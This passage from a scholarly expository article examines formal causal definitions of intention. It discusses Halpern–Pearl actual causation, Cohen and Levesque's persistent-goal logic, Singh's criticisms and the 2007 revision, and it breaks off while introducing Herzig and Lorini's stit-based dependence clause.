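# Causal accounts of intention in formal models of agency

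## Intention, causal dependence and causal models

A causal account of intention holds that an agent intends an outcome only if she believes that the outcome depends causally on what she does. Such accounts belong to the formal theory of agency, in which logicians, philosophers and computer scientists try to state exactly what it is to believe, want, choose or intend something. Intention has been one of the harder notions to define. People foresee many things that they do not intend. For example, a surgeon knows that her cut will leave a scar, but few would say that she intends the scar. People also act and then get what they wanted by luck. Someone who wants her rival to fall from power may pour a cup of coffee and then read that the rival has resigned, but she did not pour the coffee to bring that about.

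A definition that uses only wants, expectations and the order of events cannot easily exclude the coffee. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published the first influential formal theory in 1990, using roughly those elements. Later definitions add a belief about causal dependence, but differ on what kind of dependence the agent must believe in.

### Three uses of the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. For example, suppose that on Monday Ana intends to burn down her garage on Friday. On Friday she burns it down intentionally, not by accident, and with the intention of collecting the insurance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew much the same division when writing about punishment, and called the first kind "bare intention". Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces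 of Intention*, objects that Hart's label hides the larger plans to which such intentions usually belong.

These uses do not always apply together. A reviewer can intend to write a review without having opened the book, so an intention for the future can exist before any action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a converse case from Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1957 book *Intention* founded the modern debate. A man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. On the encyclopedia's reading, he poisons the people inside intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends to harm them.

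Bratman gives a subtler case. A player steers two "missiles" at once, one with each hand, towards targets in two video games. Both games are hard, and she knows that the machines are linked so that they shut down if she is about to hit both targets. Trying for both still makes sense, because it improves her chance of hitting one. If she hits one target through skill, in just the way she was trying to, she hits it intentionally. But if she intended to hit that target, she must have intended to hit the other as well, since she was trying for it in exactly the same way. She would then have had two intentions that she knew she could not carry out together. That would be irrational, but her strategy is rational. Bratman concludes that she hit the target intentionally without intending to hit it, though she did intend something.

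Not everyone accepts that conclusion, but the case shows that a definition of one use will not automatically fit the others. Most causal definitions concern the intention with which someone acts. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner explicitly distinguish whether an agent intended to perform an act from whether she intended a given outcome in performing it. They define the first in a few lines and spend most of their effort on the second. For Ana, the second question is whether she set the fire to get the money, and whether she also wanted the smoke to get into her neighbour's washing or only expected it to.

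### What intentions do

Most of the formal literature starts from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who begins with intentions for the future and examines their role in a person's thinking. People have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they settle some matters in advance. Bratman illustrates this in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) with his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening.

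The plan requires him to work out a means of getting from the hotel to the airport. His plans also rule out options that conflict with them. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he has already arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he excludes the limousine before comparing options. He then weighs the remaining two, a cab and a bus, for speed, convenience and cost. Finally, the intention controls what he does. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one.

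The last role includes keeping track of success. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci quotes an example from Bratman's 1987 book, in which a pilot intends to bomb a school and learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another one. The pilot will try to keep track of them and take the bombs there. Cohen and Levesque's list of what a theory of intention must explain, reproduced on the survey page *Cohen and Levesque* (1994), includes agents' monitoring of whether their intentions are succeeding and their inclination to try again after a failure.

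Desires need not be consistent with each other in the way intentions must be. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing there is no time for both. As Bratman points out, it would be irrational to intend both while knowing this.

The three roles describe a state that lasts for hours or days, while Ana's reason for striking the match is a fact about one choice, so the roles do not define the intention with which someone acts. They can still be used to check such a definition. Ana will strike another match if the first goes out, because without a fire there is no payout, but she will not fan the smoke back if the wind carries it away from her neighbour's washing. A definition that counted the smoke among her intended outcomes would therefore fit badly with her behaviour.

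### Two places for causation

Causation can enter an account of Ana's crime in two ways. First, she has beliefs about causes. She thinks that the payout depends on the fire and the fire on her match, and this belief is part of what makes it true that she acts for the money. Second, her intention (or her desire and belief) causes her hand to move. Donald Davidson's causal theory of action, and the long argument over whether he was right, concern this second link, between her state of mind and her body.

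Either can be present without the other. Suppose the insurer cancelled Ana's policy last month, but she never received the letter. She still burns the garage intending to collect, and her intention moves her hand in the ordinary way, although no payout depends on the fire. The dependence that matters for the first place is the one she believes in, whether or not it exists. Suppose instead that the policy is valid, but the thought of what she is about to do makes her hand tremble, and she drops the lit match before she has decided to. Her beliefs about the fire and the money are all correct, but her state of mind caused the movement only by accident, so it seems wrong to say that she burned the garage down intentionally.

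A theorist can therefore take a position on one without taking a position on the other. Di Nucci, for example, rests his argument about bombing on the pilots' causal beliefs, meaning beliefs about what leads to what, such as whether destroying a munitions plant will weaken the enemy. He adds in a footnote that talking in this way does not commit him to causalism, the view that we explain actions by their mental causes, which he has criticised elsewhere. In nearly all the formal definitions of intention that are called "causal", the required causation is likewise in the content of the agent's beliefs.

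### Structural causal models

"The outcome depends on my action" needs an exact meaning before it can be used in a definition. That meaning usually comes from the theory of structural causal models, in the form that Halpern and Judea Pearl gave it from 2001 onwards. A structural causal model has two kinds of variable. Factors outside the model fix the *exogenous* variables, while each *endogenous* variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of the other variables. The equations must contain no loops, so the endogenous variables can be ordered such that none influences an earlier one. A *context* is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables. Given a context, solving the equations in order gives exactly one value for each endogenous variable.

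The standard illustration is about two children and a bottle. Suzy throws a rock at the bottle and shatters it. Billy is standing by with a rock of his own, and would have thrown it, and shattered the bottle, if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this with three variables that take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). The context settles whether Suzy throws. The equations for the other two are

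BT = 1 − ST

BS = ST or BT

The first equation makes Billy throw exactly when Suzy does not, and the second makes the bottle shatter if at least one of them throws. In the context where Suzy throws (ST = 1), Billy does not (BT = 0) and the bottle shatters (BS = 1).

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. To carry it out, one replaces the variable's equation with that value, leaves every other equation alone and solves again. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these equations work in one direction only. Suppose that Suzy throws and someone also forces Billy to throw, so that BT = 1. In ordinary algebra, substituting this value into BT = 1 − ST would give ST = 0. In the causal model, the intervention has removed that equation, so Suzy still throws.

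The simplest kind of causal dependence can be defined using interventions. An event X = x is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if both actually happen and setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome. The name comes from the law, where courts ask whether the harm would have occurred but for what the defendant did.

### Why Suzy's throw is a cause

If Suzy does not throw (ST = 0), Billy's equation gives BT = 1, and therefore BS = 1. The bottle shatters whether or not she throws, so the shattering does not depend on her throw in the but-for sense. Yet her rock broke the bottle, and hardly anyone would deny that her throw was a cause. In this pattern, which philosophers call preemption, one cause produces the result before a backup that would otherwise have produced it.

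Halpern and Pearl's notion of *actual cause* repairs the test. The version in current use, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), has three conditions, usually labelled AC1 to AC3. The candidate cause X = x may be one event or several taken together.

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables (possibly empty) and an alternative value x′ such that, if one holds the variables in W at the values they actually had and sets X to x′, the outcome does not occur.
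- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The second condition is the most important. When W is empty, it is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. When W is not empty, we can hold part of what actually happened fixed while supposing that the action did not occur.

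In the actual case Billy did not throw. So put BT in W, hold it at 0, and set ST to 0.

| | ST | BT | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, Billy's not throwing held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row satisfies AC2. AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle broke, and AC3 holds because the candidate cause is a single event, so nothing can be removed from it. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause of the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it. The last row excludes Billy's backup throw to isolate the route from Suzy's rock to the bottle, which may look artificial because Billy would in fact have thrown.

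In Halpern's version, both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. The three variables are too few to represent this, because Suzy and Billy play identical parts in "BS = ST or BT" and no variable shows whose rock broke the bottle. Under the 2015 conditions, neither throw alone is a cause; only the two together are. The remedy is to add a variable for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and another for Billy's rock hitting it, where Billy's hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle breaks whatever we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits it. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause and Billy's is not, which is the answer most people give, but this result depends on the choice of variables as well as on the definition.

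The three conditions are one version of a definition that is still being revised. Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 version let the variables in W take values they did not actually have, and needed a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Counterexamples led to a revision in 2005 and then to the version above. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several reconstructions by Sander Beckers, including one on which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) carries the definition over to David Lewis's possible-worlds semantics for counterfactuals, which has no equations. Even so, *Counterfactual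 Spaces* (2026) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as still the most influential account of actual causality.

The difference between but-for dependence and actual causation matters more for intention than the details of these revisions. Suppose Suzy knows that Billy is waiting to throw if she doesn't, and she throws because she wants the bottle broken. She does not intend the bottle to shatter if intending an outcome requires believing that it would not happen without one's action, but she can intend it if intending requires only believing that one's action will be an actual cause.

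### Uncertainty, utility and belief

Suzy may not be sure about Billy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent this with an *epistemic state*, which consists of a set of causal models paired with contexts, a probability for each pair, and a utility for each way things could turn out. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. An agent maximises expected utility if no available action has a higher expected utility than the one she chooses.

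Probabilities also make dependence a matter of degree. Suppose Suzy thinks it 90 per cent likely that Billy is waiting with his rock and 10 per cent likely that he has gone home. She then believes the bottle is certain to shatter if she throws and has a 0.9 probability of shattering if she doesn't, so her throw raises the probability by 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this difference as one factor in measuring how much blame someone deserves for an outcome.

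Logicians who write about intention mostly treat belief as all-or-nothing. They start with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and say that an agent believes a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible. (This implies that she believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs, which is true of no real person.) On this definition, an uncertain Suzy does not believe that the shattering depends on her throw, because in some of the worlds she considers possible Billy is waiting. She also does not believe that the shattering would happen anyway, because in others he has gone home.

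## Defining intention by goals and sequences of events

Cohen and Levesque, who first presented their theory in 1987, treat belief in this all-or-nothing way. According to the survey page *Cohen and Levesque*, they wanted a definition of intention to support a theory of speech acts, and other researchers later applied the logic to conflict and cooperation in dialogues between agents. They define intention in terms of beliefs, goals and events, while most rival logics take it as a basic notion with its own axioms. Their definition therefore lets a reader work out exactly which cases count as intention.

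In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) looked for the principles that keep a rational agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions in balance, particularly the conditions under which the agent may give up a goal. They concluded that to intend something is to have chosen it as a goal and to be unwilling to drop it without a good reason, a view summed up in the title of their best-known paper, *Intention is choice with commitment*.

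### Worlds as courses of events

In this logic, a possible world is one complete course of events from the past into the future, without branching. Moments are ordered like the integers, with exactly one event between each moment and the next, and each event has a single agent. The modeller specifies other facts, such as whether it is dark, separately for each moment of each world.

Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis that restates most of the logic, points out that the semantics contains no causal links between actions and facts. To represent that matches set fire to garages, a modeler can only include worlds where a burning garage follows the match and leave out worlds where it does not.

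The language has the following building blocks, where x is an agent, a and b are actions and p is any statement:

- **(HAPPENS x a)**: a occurs next, and x alone does it.
- **(DONE x a)**: a has just occurred, and x alone did it.
- **a; b**: a occurs, then b.
- **p?**: a test that takes no time and succeeds if p is true at that moment.
- **◇p** and **□p**: p is true now or at some later time; p is true from now on.
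- **(LATER p)**: p is false now but will be true at some time.

(HAPPENS x a; p?) means that x is about to do a, and then p holds. The definitions of intention use no other relation between an action and its outcome.

Two further operators describe the agent's mind. (BEL x p) means that p is true in every world x considers possible. (GOAL x p) means that p is true in every world x has chosen. The chosen worlds must be among those x considers possible, a constraint Cohen and Levesque call *realism*. Realism stops agents from pursuing what they think cannot happen, but it also makes everything they believe one of their goals. If Ana is sure that it will rain on Friday, then it rains on Friday in all the worlds she considers possible, and therefore in all the worlds she has chosen, so rain on Friday is one of her goals in this sense, even if she hates rain.

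### From goals to commitments

An *achievement goal* is a goal that something should become true which the agent believes is not true yet:

(A-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Achievement goals can come and go from one moment to the next. To get commitment, Cohen and Levesque add a clause about how the goal may end, and call the result a *persistent goal*:

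(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (A-GOAL x p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]

In words, x has p as an achievement goal and stops having it only once she believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. (The symbol ∨ means "or".) If Ana has a persistent goal that her garage burns, she does not forget about it or lose interest.

In their lecture slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) point out an odd result of the belief conditions. An agent can have the achievement goal that p is true and she does not believe it. For example, Ana may want her friends to be planning a party without her knowing. She can never believe that this has come true, so she can never give up the goal as achieved. Herzig and Lorini avoid the problem by making the agent's goal to come to believe p.

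The persistence clause is also very strict, as Cohen and Levesque recognised. A weaker version also allows an agent to drop a goal when her reason for it no longer holds. If Ana learns that the insurer has cancelled her policy, she can give up the goal of a fire without believing that it has happened or that it never will.

### Intending an action and intending an outcome

Cohen and Levesque define intentions as persistent goals of a special kind, in which the agent does something herself and knows what she is doing. The definition for actions is

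(INTEND1 x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))

An agent x intends to do an action a when she has a persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that she was about to do it. If Ana intends to ring a bell and makes it ring by accidentally knocking it over, she has not satisfied her intention, because she did not believe just beforehand that she was about to ring it.

The definition for outcomes is longer, because an agent can intend an outcome before she has settled how to reach it:

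(INTEND2 x p) ≡ (P-GOAL x ∃e (DONE x (PLAN ∧ OPEN)?; e; p?))

Here PLAN and OPEN abbreviate two conditions on the agent's state of mind:

- **PLAN**: (BEL x ∃e′ (HAPPENS x e′; p?))
- **OPEN**: ¬(GOAL x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?))

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and e and e′ are sequences of events. The agent x has a persistent goal of having done some sequence e at the end of which p holds. Two conditions must be true just before she starts e. She must believe that she is about to do some sequence e′ that will end with p, and she must not have the goal that e fail to end with p. The first condition requires her to think she has a plan. The second allows what she actually does to differ from that plan, as long as it is still a way of getting p that her goals leave open. Together they are meant to exclude cases in which she brings about p by accident, as when Roderick Chisholm's nephew sets out to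 kill his uncle and runs him over by mistake on the way.

### What the theory achieves

Bratman's three roles for intentions follow fairly directly from these definitions. An agent who intends an outcome needs to find a means, since she can fulfil the intention only by doing something she expects to end with that outcome. She also keeps track of whether she succeeds. If she tries and notices that she has failed, she believes neither that she has succeeded nor that success is impossible, so the persistent goal remains and she has reason to try again.

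The third role is to exclude options that conflict with existing plans, as Bratman's plan to meet a friend excluded the afternoon limousine. Suppose he believes that taking the limousine would rule out the meeting for good. Then no world he considers possible contains the limousine ride followed by the meeting. Realism, which looked strange in the case of Friday's rain, is useful here because it limits his choice to those worlds, so he cannot intend to take the limousine and then meet his friend.

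Foreseen side effects are harder to handle. Ana believes that a fire in her garage will put smoke into her neighbour's washing. If she has the fire as a goal, there is smoke in every world she has chosen, so she has the smoke as a goal too. Cohen and Levesque avoid concluding that she intends the smoke by requiring intended goals to be persistent, meaning that an agent drops them only after coming to believe that they have been achieved or never will be. Suppose the wind turns before she strikes the match, and she is no longer sure about the smoke. She still has the goal of fire, but some of the worlds she has chosen are now free of smoke. She has dropped the goal of smoke without believing either of these things about it, so it was not a persistent goal and she never intended it.

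Creel lists the inferences that fail for this sort of reason. An agent can have a persistent goal of p without having a persistent goal of q, even if she will always believe that p always brings about q. For example, if the garage collapses before Ana can light it, she drops the goal of fire because she believes it is now impossible. She then drops the goal of smoke too, although for all she knows smoke may still reach the washing from somewhere else.

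This keeps Ana from counting as intending the smoke only if something goes wrong. The persistence clause covers only the course of events that actually occurs, not what she would do if the wind turned. If the wind holds and she never doubts that the smoke will come, she keeps the goal of smoke until she smells it and meets every clause of the definition, so whether she intended the smoke depends on the weather. Creel says that Cohen and Levesque admit their solution is imperfect. In their 2007 paper *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, which has the same title as the thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger keep this treatment of side effects in their own version and concede that it gives the right answer "for the wrong reasons".

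### Breakfast before sunrise

Herzig and Lorini give a counterexample to what they call a rough version of the definition. On that version, x intends p if she has a persistent goal that p and, in all the worlds she has chosen, she at some time does something after which she believes p. In their example, someone wants it to be sunny and eats her breakfast immediately before sunrise. She meets both conditions, so the definition implies that she intends the sunrise. Herzig and Lorini attribute this to the lack of any causal connection between the action and p.

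INTEND2 has more clauses than the rough version, and one of them might exclude the sunrise. We can check this by considering the moment before she starts to eat, when it is dark. She believes that she is about to have breakfast and that the sun will be up when she has finished. INTEND2 requires her to have a persistent goal whose object, D, is to have done something, in the right frame of mind, at the end of which the sun is up.

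1. She believes that D is false now, because it is dark.
2. She believes that D will be true after breakfast. The sun will be up, and she will have started eating in the belief that she was about to do something that would end with the sun up. She also does not have it as a goal that breakfast should end in darkness, because she believes that it won't, and agents cannot have goals that contradict their beliefs.
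3. Since she believes that D will come true, realism makes it one of her goals.
4. She keeps this goal until she puts down her cup, sees the sun and believes that D is true.

She therefore intends the sunrise under the full definition as well. This conclusion does not depend on her wish for sun, so a night worker who would rather it stayed dark, but who eats at the same time with the same beliefs, also intends the sunrise.

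The timing of breakfast does not matter much either. INTEND2 requires p to be true when the agent finishes her sequence of actions, but it does not require p to be false when she starts. Suppose she sleeps until ten and expects to do the washing-up afterwards. During the night, while it is dark, she believes that she will later knowingly do the washing-up and that the sun will be up when she finishes. The same four steps apply.

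An obvious correction is to require that p be false just before she acts, by replacing "e; p?" with "¬p?; e; p?". Cohen and Levesque use this longer expression in a theorem about futile intentions, which Creel and colleagues restate. According to the theorem, if x believes that someone else is going to achieve p, and that p can be achieved only once, then x does not intend p. INTEND2 is too weak for this theorem without the correction, because x could still do her washing-up after the other person had achieved p. The correction excludes the washing-up but not the breakfast, since it was dark before she ate and light afterwards. The theorem does not exclude the breakfast either, because in its sense an agent achieves p just by acting while p is false and having p true at the end. Her breakfast was the only event between darkness and daylight, so in this logic she, rather than someone else,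 achieved the sunrise.

A modeller could reply that the sunrise should be a separate event, with nature as its agent. Breakfast would then end before sunrise, and the corrected definition would give the right answer. However, it would give the wrong answer about Ana. She receives her money when the insurer pays it, not at the end of anything she alone does, so on the corrected definition she cannot intend the payout. On the original definition she can, but only because the money will still be in her account the next time she does something. The washing-up counted as a way of making the sun rise for the same reason. Herzig and Lorini make a related complaint about their rough version, which they credit to the computer scientist David Sadek. It is too strong as well as too weak, because an agent may intend to get what she wants by asking someone else to act.

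The definition has to count the insurer's payment as a result of what Ana did without counting the sunrise as a result of breakfast. No rule based on who acts last or when p becomes true can do this in general, because the two cases can have the same order of events.

### Singh's three problems

The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised three problems with the theory in his 1992 paper *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions*, which is the best-known criticism of it.

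The first is about success. Cohen and Levesque prove that an agent's persistent goal will come true if she is always right when she believes that it has come true, and if she does not come to believe it impossible before she drops it. The proof is short:

1. Agents do not keep a goal for ever. (This is an assumption of the theory.)
2. By the definition of a persistent goal, before she drops it she believes that it has come true or that it never will.
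3. By hypothesis, she does not come to believe that it never will.
4. So at some time she believes that it has come true, and since she is always right about this, it has.

Singh's example, which Creel quotes, is the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh can easily have this persistent goal, never come to believe that Kohl will not get there, and be reliable about whether Kohl is there. It follows that Kohl will reach the summit, even though neither of them needs to try and Kohl does not need to know that anyone had the goal.

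Each step of the proof is valid, but the first assumes that the agent will not want the same thing forever. Combined with the rule that she may give up only on certain grounds, this implies that events in the world will eventually provide those grounds, so the assumption is much stronger than the claim about her psychology it seems to be. In the book chapter *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Singh comments on the theorem that "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence" and calls this backwards, because a change in an agent's state of mind cannot make external events happen.

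Singh's own theory guarantees success only to an agent who knows how to get what she intends and acts on that knowledge. Someone who intends to swim across a river may fail because she walks away from the bank, or because she only knows how to cross rivers by bridge. The agent has a strategy, and an action counts as part of carrying it out only if she knows that, however the action turns out, she will know how to complete the strategy. This condition concerns what her actions can bring about across several possible futures, and a single sequence of events gives no information about that.

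Singh's second problem is that, under the definition, nobody can intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose Ana intentionally rings an alarm and wants to ring it again immediately. To intend the second ring, she must have a persistent goal of having rung the alarm immediately after believing she was about to ring it. She can have a persistent goal only if she believes its object is false. But she knows she has just done this, so her second ring cannot be intentional.

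The third problem arises when someone interleaves the steps of two plans. Say that Ana intends to make bread, by kneading dough and then baking it, and to do her laundry, by loading the machine and then hanging out the clothes. She has not decided how to fit these together. She kneads the dough, loads the machine, bakes the bread and hangs out the clothes. She has not done "knead; bake", because she loaded the machine in between. She could have intended the four-step sequence only if she had known the order before she began. This is a problem for INTEND1, the definition for actions, but less so for INTEND2, which requires only a belief that some sequence or other will end with bread.

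### The repair of 2007

Creel and colleagues accept all three criticisms and revise the theory to meet them. They conclude from the alarm example that people intend an action for what they expect it to achieve, not for its own sake. The second ring has a different purpose from the first because it is meant to warn whoever is within earshot now, rather than whoever was there a second ago. Similarly, a lumberjack who swings an axe twenty times wants each swing to deepen the cut.

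To put this into the logic, they add expected outcomes, each of which is a set of worlds, and a new test, s¿, which succeeds if the current world belongs to the outcome s. They then distinguish two strengths of intention. The weak kind is a commitment for the future:

(WEAK-INTEND1 x a) ≡ ∃s (P-GOAL x (DONE x a; s¿))

So x weakly intends an action if there is some outcome such that she has a persistent goal of having done the action with that outcome. The matching definition for a statement p is

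(WEAK-INTEND2 x p) ≡ (P-GOAL x ∃a (DONE x a; p?))

That is, she weakly intends p if she has a persistent goal of having done something after which p holds. The belief clauses of the original definitions have gone. They return in a simpler form in the strong kind of intention, which an agent has when she is about to act:

(INTEND′1 x a) ≡ ∃s [(BEL x (HAPPENS x a; s¿)) ∧ (P-GOAL x (DONE x a; s¿))]

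(INTEND′2 x p) ≡ (WEAK-INTEND2 x p) ∧ ∃e (BEL x (HAPPENS x e; p?))

An agent strongly intends p only if there is a particular sequence of events that she believes she is about to do and believes will end with p.

This handles the bread and laundry example well, because Ana can weakly intend to have bread and clean clothes without knowing the order of the steps, and form a strong intention for each step when she comes to it. However, a weak intention can come true by accident. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that Chisholm's nephew fulfils his weak intention when he runs over his uncle, though he had no strong intention to do what he did.

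For the Kohl problem, they add an assumption that agents do not put things off forever. If an agent has a persistent goal p and does not drop it as impossible, then at some time she forms a strong intention to achieve it. If she is also right in believing that what she is about to do will end with p, then p comes true. In the thesis, Creel says that the revised theory gives up the old assumption that agents eventually drop every goal. It has to, because Singh's unwelcome theorem follows from that assumption, and adding another assumption cannot block a valid proof. The revised theory no longer implies that Kohl reaches the summit without anyone acting. Somebody must first do something that she rightly believes will end with Kohl on the summit. Her action need not help him, and could even be eating her breakfast if she knows that he is one step from the top.

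The repair of the alarm case has a flaw as printed. The new test checks only whether the current world belongs to the outcome, and a world is a whole course of events, with no particular moment marked. Suppose Ana has just rung the alarm and knows it. To intend another ring with outcome s, she must believe it false that she has just rung the alarm with outcome s. Since she knows that she has just rung it, she must believe that her world does not belong to s. But she must also have the goal of later having rung the alarm with outcome s, which requires the worlds she has chosen to belong to s. She has to choose among the worlds she considers possible, and none of them belong to s. So she still cannot intend to ring twice in a row, for any outcome. Defining an outcome as a set of moments in worlds, instead of a set of whole worlds, would fix this, because the state of affairs after the second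 ring could then belong to the outcome when the state of affairs after the first does not. The examples of the alarm and the lumberjack already seem to rely on something like this.

The sunrise case remains a problem after the repair, with or without this correction. The woman at breakfast satisfies INTEND′2 because she has a persistent goal of having done something after which the sun is up, by the same argument as before, and she believes that she is about to eat and that the sun will then be up. She also satisfies INTEND′1 for the action of eating breakfast, with the sunrise as its expected outcome. Creel and colleagues wanted every intended action to have a purpose, but their formula accepts any outcome that the agent expects to follow the action, so it still links the two only by their order in time.

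### Commitment as the aim, and causation as background

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who later defined intention using causal models, attribute the difficulty to the theory's language, which cannot easily express counterfactuals or utility.

The first question, a counterfactual one, is whether the woman believes that the sun would have risen if she had not eaten. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, her beliefs depend only on the worlds she considers possible. Cohen and Levesque assume that an agent has a belief about each of her own basic actions, either that it comes next or that it does not. Just before breakfast, she therefore eats in every world she considers possible. The ordinary "if … then" of logic is true whenever its first part is false, so she believes both "if I do not eat now, the sun will rise" and "if I do not eat now, the sun will not rise". We cannot tell from these beliefs whether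 she thinks that breakfast makes any difference.

Utility would help with the different question of whether the agent cares about the outcome at all. The model separates the worlds she has chosen from the rest but does not rank them. Every world Ana has chosen contains the fire, the smoke, the money and Friday's rain. The model does not show that she would gladly do without the smoke but would not strike the match without the money.

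One defence is that Cohen and Levesque were asking how an agent should hold on to her goals over time and when she should let them go. That question concerns intention for the future, and a theory that answers it need not also explain the intention with which someone acts. Cohen and Levesque also offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents and only as an approximation to a theory of human action. A designer who wants a robot that remembers its task, tries again after a failure and stops when the task is done or hopeless will find much of what she needs in these principles. Creel mentions an industrial robotics application and a system for teamwork between agents, both drawing on a theory of joint intention that rests on Cohen and Levesque's work.

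This is a fair reply to the sunrise case as an objection to the whole project, but a less convincing defence of INTEND2, whose clauses about plans are meant to link what the agent does to the outcome she wants. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, also criticises the account of commitment. He considers Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises that he does not want to suffer through the training. Joe does not believe that he has been to Mars or that he could never go. He also still has his reason for going, since he would like the history books to mention him as a pioneer. The definition therefore implies that he was never committed to going, and so never intended to go.

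Singh argues that relaxing the rule so that agents keep an intention for as long as it is worth having makes the rule empty, because an agent who works out what is best at every moment has no use for intentions. He proposes instead that an agent decide at the outset how much effort an intention is worth and reconsider only after spending that effort. In the book chapter *Intentions*, Singh adds that Cohen and Levesque conflate what it is to have an intention with when one ought to revise it. Later theories of commitment mostly separate the two.

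Another defence is that a theory of intention does not have to explain causation, because another theory can. Creel describes his subject as "a theory of intention, not a theory of everything", and leaves the nature of causality to whoever builds the model. Anyone who draws up a set of possible worlds will think about what actions lead to. Any program capable of basic planning also contains information about the results of actions, usually as a list of the conditions each action needs and produces. Such a list would give a person who has eaten as the result of breakfast, so no planner would select breakfast as a way of making the sun rise.

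The program's planner never proposes the absurd intention in the sunrise case, so the program never acts on it, which probably explains why the case has not troubled people who build agents. But INTEND2 depends on what the agent believes will happen and in what order, not on what its planner proposes, so a program that can plan breakfast and predict the dawn has all the beliefs the definition requires. Adding worlds in which nobody has breakfast and the sun still rises makes no difference, because the agent knows that she is going to eat and the definition therefore excludes those worlds.

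A background theory of action can therefore exclude the sunrise only if the definition of intention uses the theory, by replacing "e; p?" with something stronger. Herzig and Lorini's own remedy is to require the agent to believe that the outcome will not occur unless she acts.

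## Requiring the belief that others will not bring the goal about

Herzig and Lorini state this requirement exactly using stit logic, a logic of agency named after the phrase "sees to it that". Its basic statement is that an agent or group sees to it that something holds, whatever everyone else does. Canavotto's *Where Responsibility Takes You* (2020) traces the approach back to St Anselm. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed the modern theory from 1988, and John Horty extended it to groups in 2001.

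### Choices that divide the possible futures

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a single course of events. Stit logic joins courses of events into a tree, in which every moment has one past but may have several possible futures. A *history* is one complete path through the tree. An agent's options at a moment divide the histories through that moment into separate sets, one for each option. By acting, she confines the future to one of these sets, and other agents and later events determine which history in that set comes about.

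Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2009), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions*, give an example in which two people, here called Max and Rosa, can each water a plant or do nothing. The plant dies if both water it or if neither does.

| | Rosa waters | Rosa does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Max waters** | plant dies | plant survives |
| **Max does nothing** | plant survives | plant dies |

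Each of the four results stands for one history. Max's choice fixes the row and Rosa's fixes the column. A group's choice contains the histories that fit what every member is doing, so Max and Rosa together fix a single result. The basic statement then has this definition:

(STIT J p) is true on a history if p is true on every history in the set that the group J chooses there.

Suppose both water the plant. Together they see to it that the plant dies. Max does not see to it alone, because his row also contains a history in which Rosa does nothing and the plant survives. The same goes for Rosa and her column.

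Stit logic assumes that agents are *independent*, which means that every combination of their present options is possible. So Rosa's present choice cannot remove any of Max's present options.

If p is true on every history through a moment, p is *settled* at that moment. On the definition above, every group then sees to it that p, even a group with no members. It sounds odd to say that anyone brought about something inevitable, so a variant called *deliberative* stit adds the condition that p is not settled. The version without this condition is usually called Chellas stit, after the logician Brian Chellas.

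### The dependence clause

Herzig and Lorini define intention as follows:

(INTEND x p) ≡ (A-GOAL x p) ∧ (BEL x ¬(STIT others ◇p))

For Herzig and Lorini, an agent x intends p if p is an achievement goal of hers and she believes that the others do not see to it that p will eventually hold. The others are all agents except x, including nature, and the belief about them is the *dependence clause*. The achievement goal is their revised kind, in which x does not yet believe p but comes to believe it in every world she has chosen.

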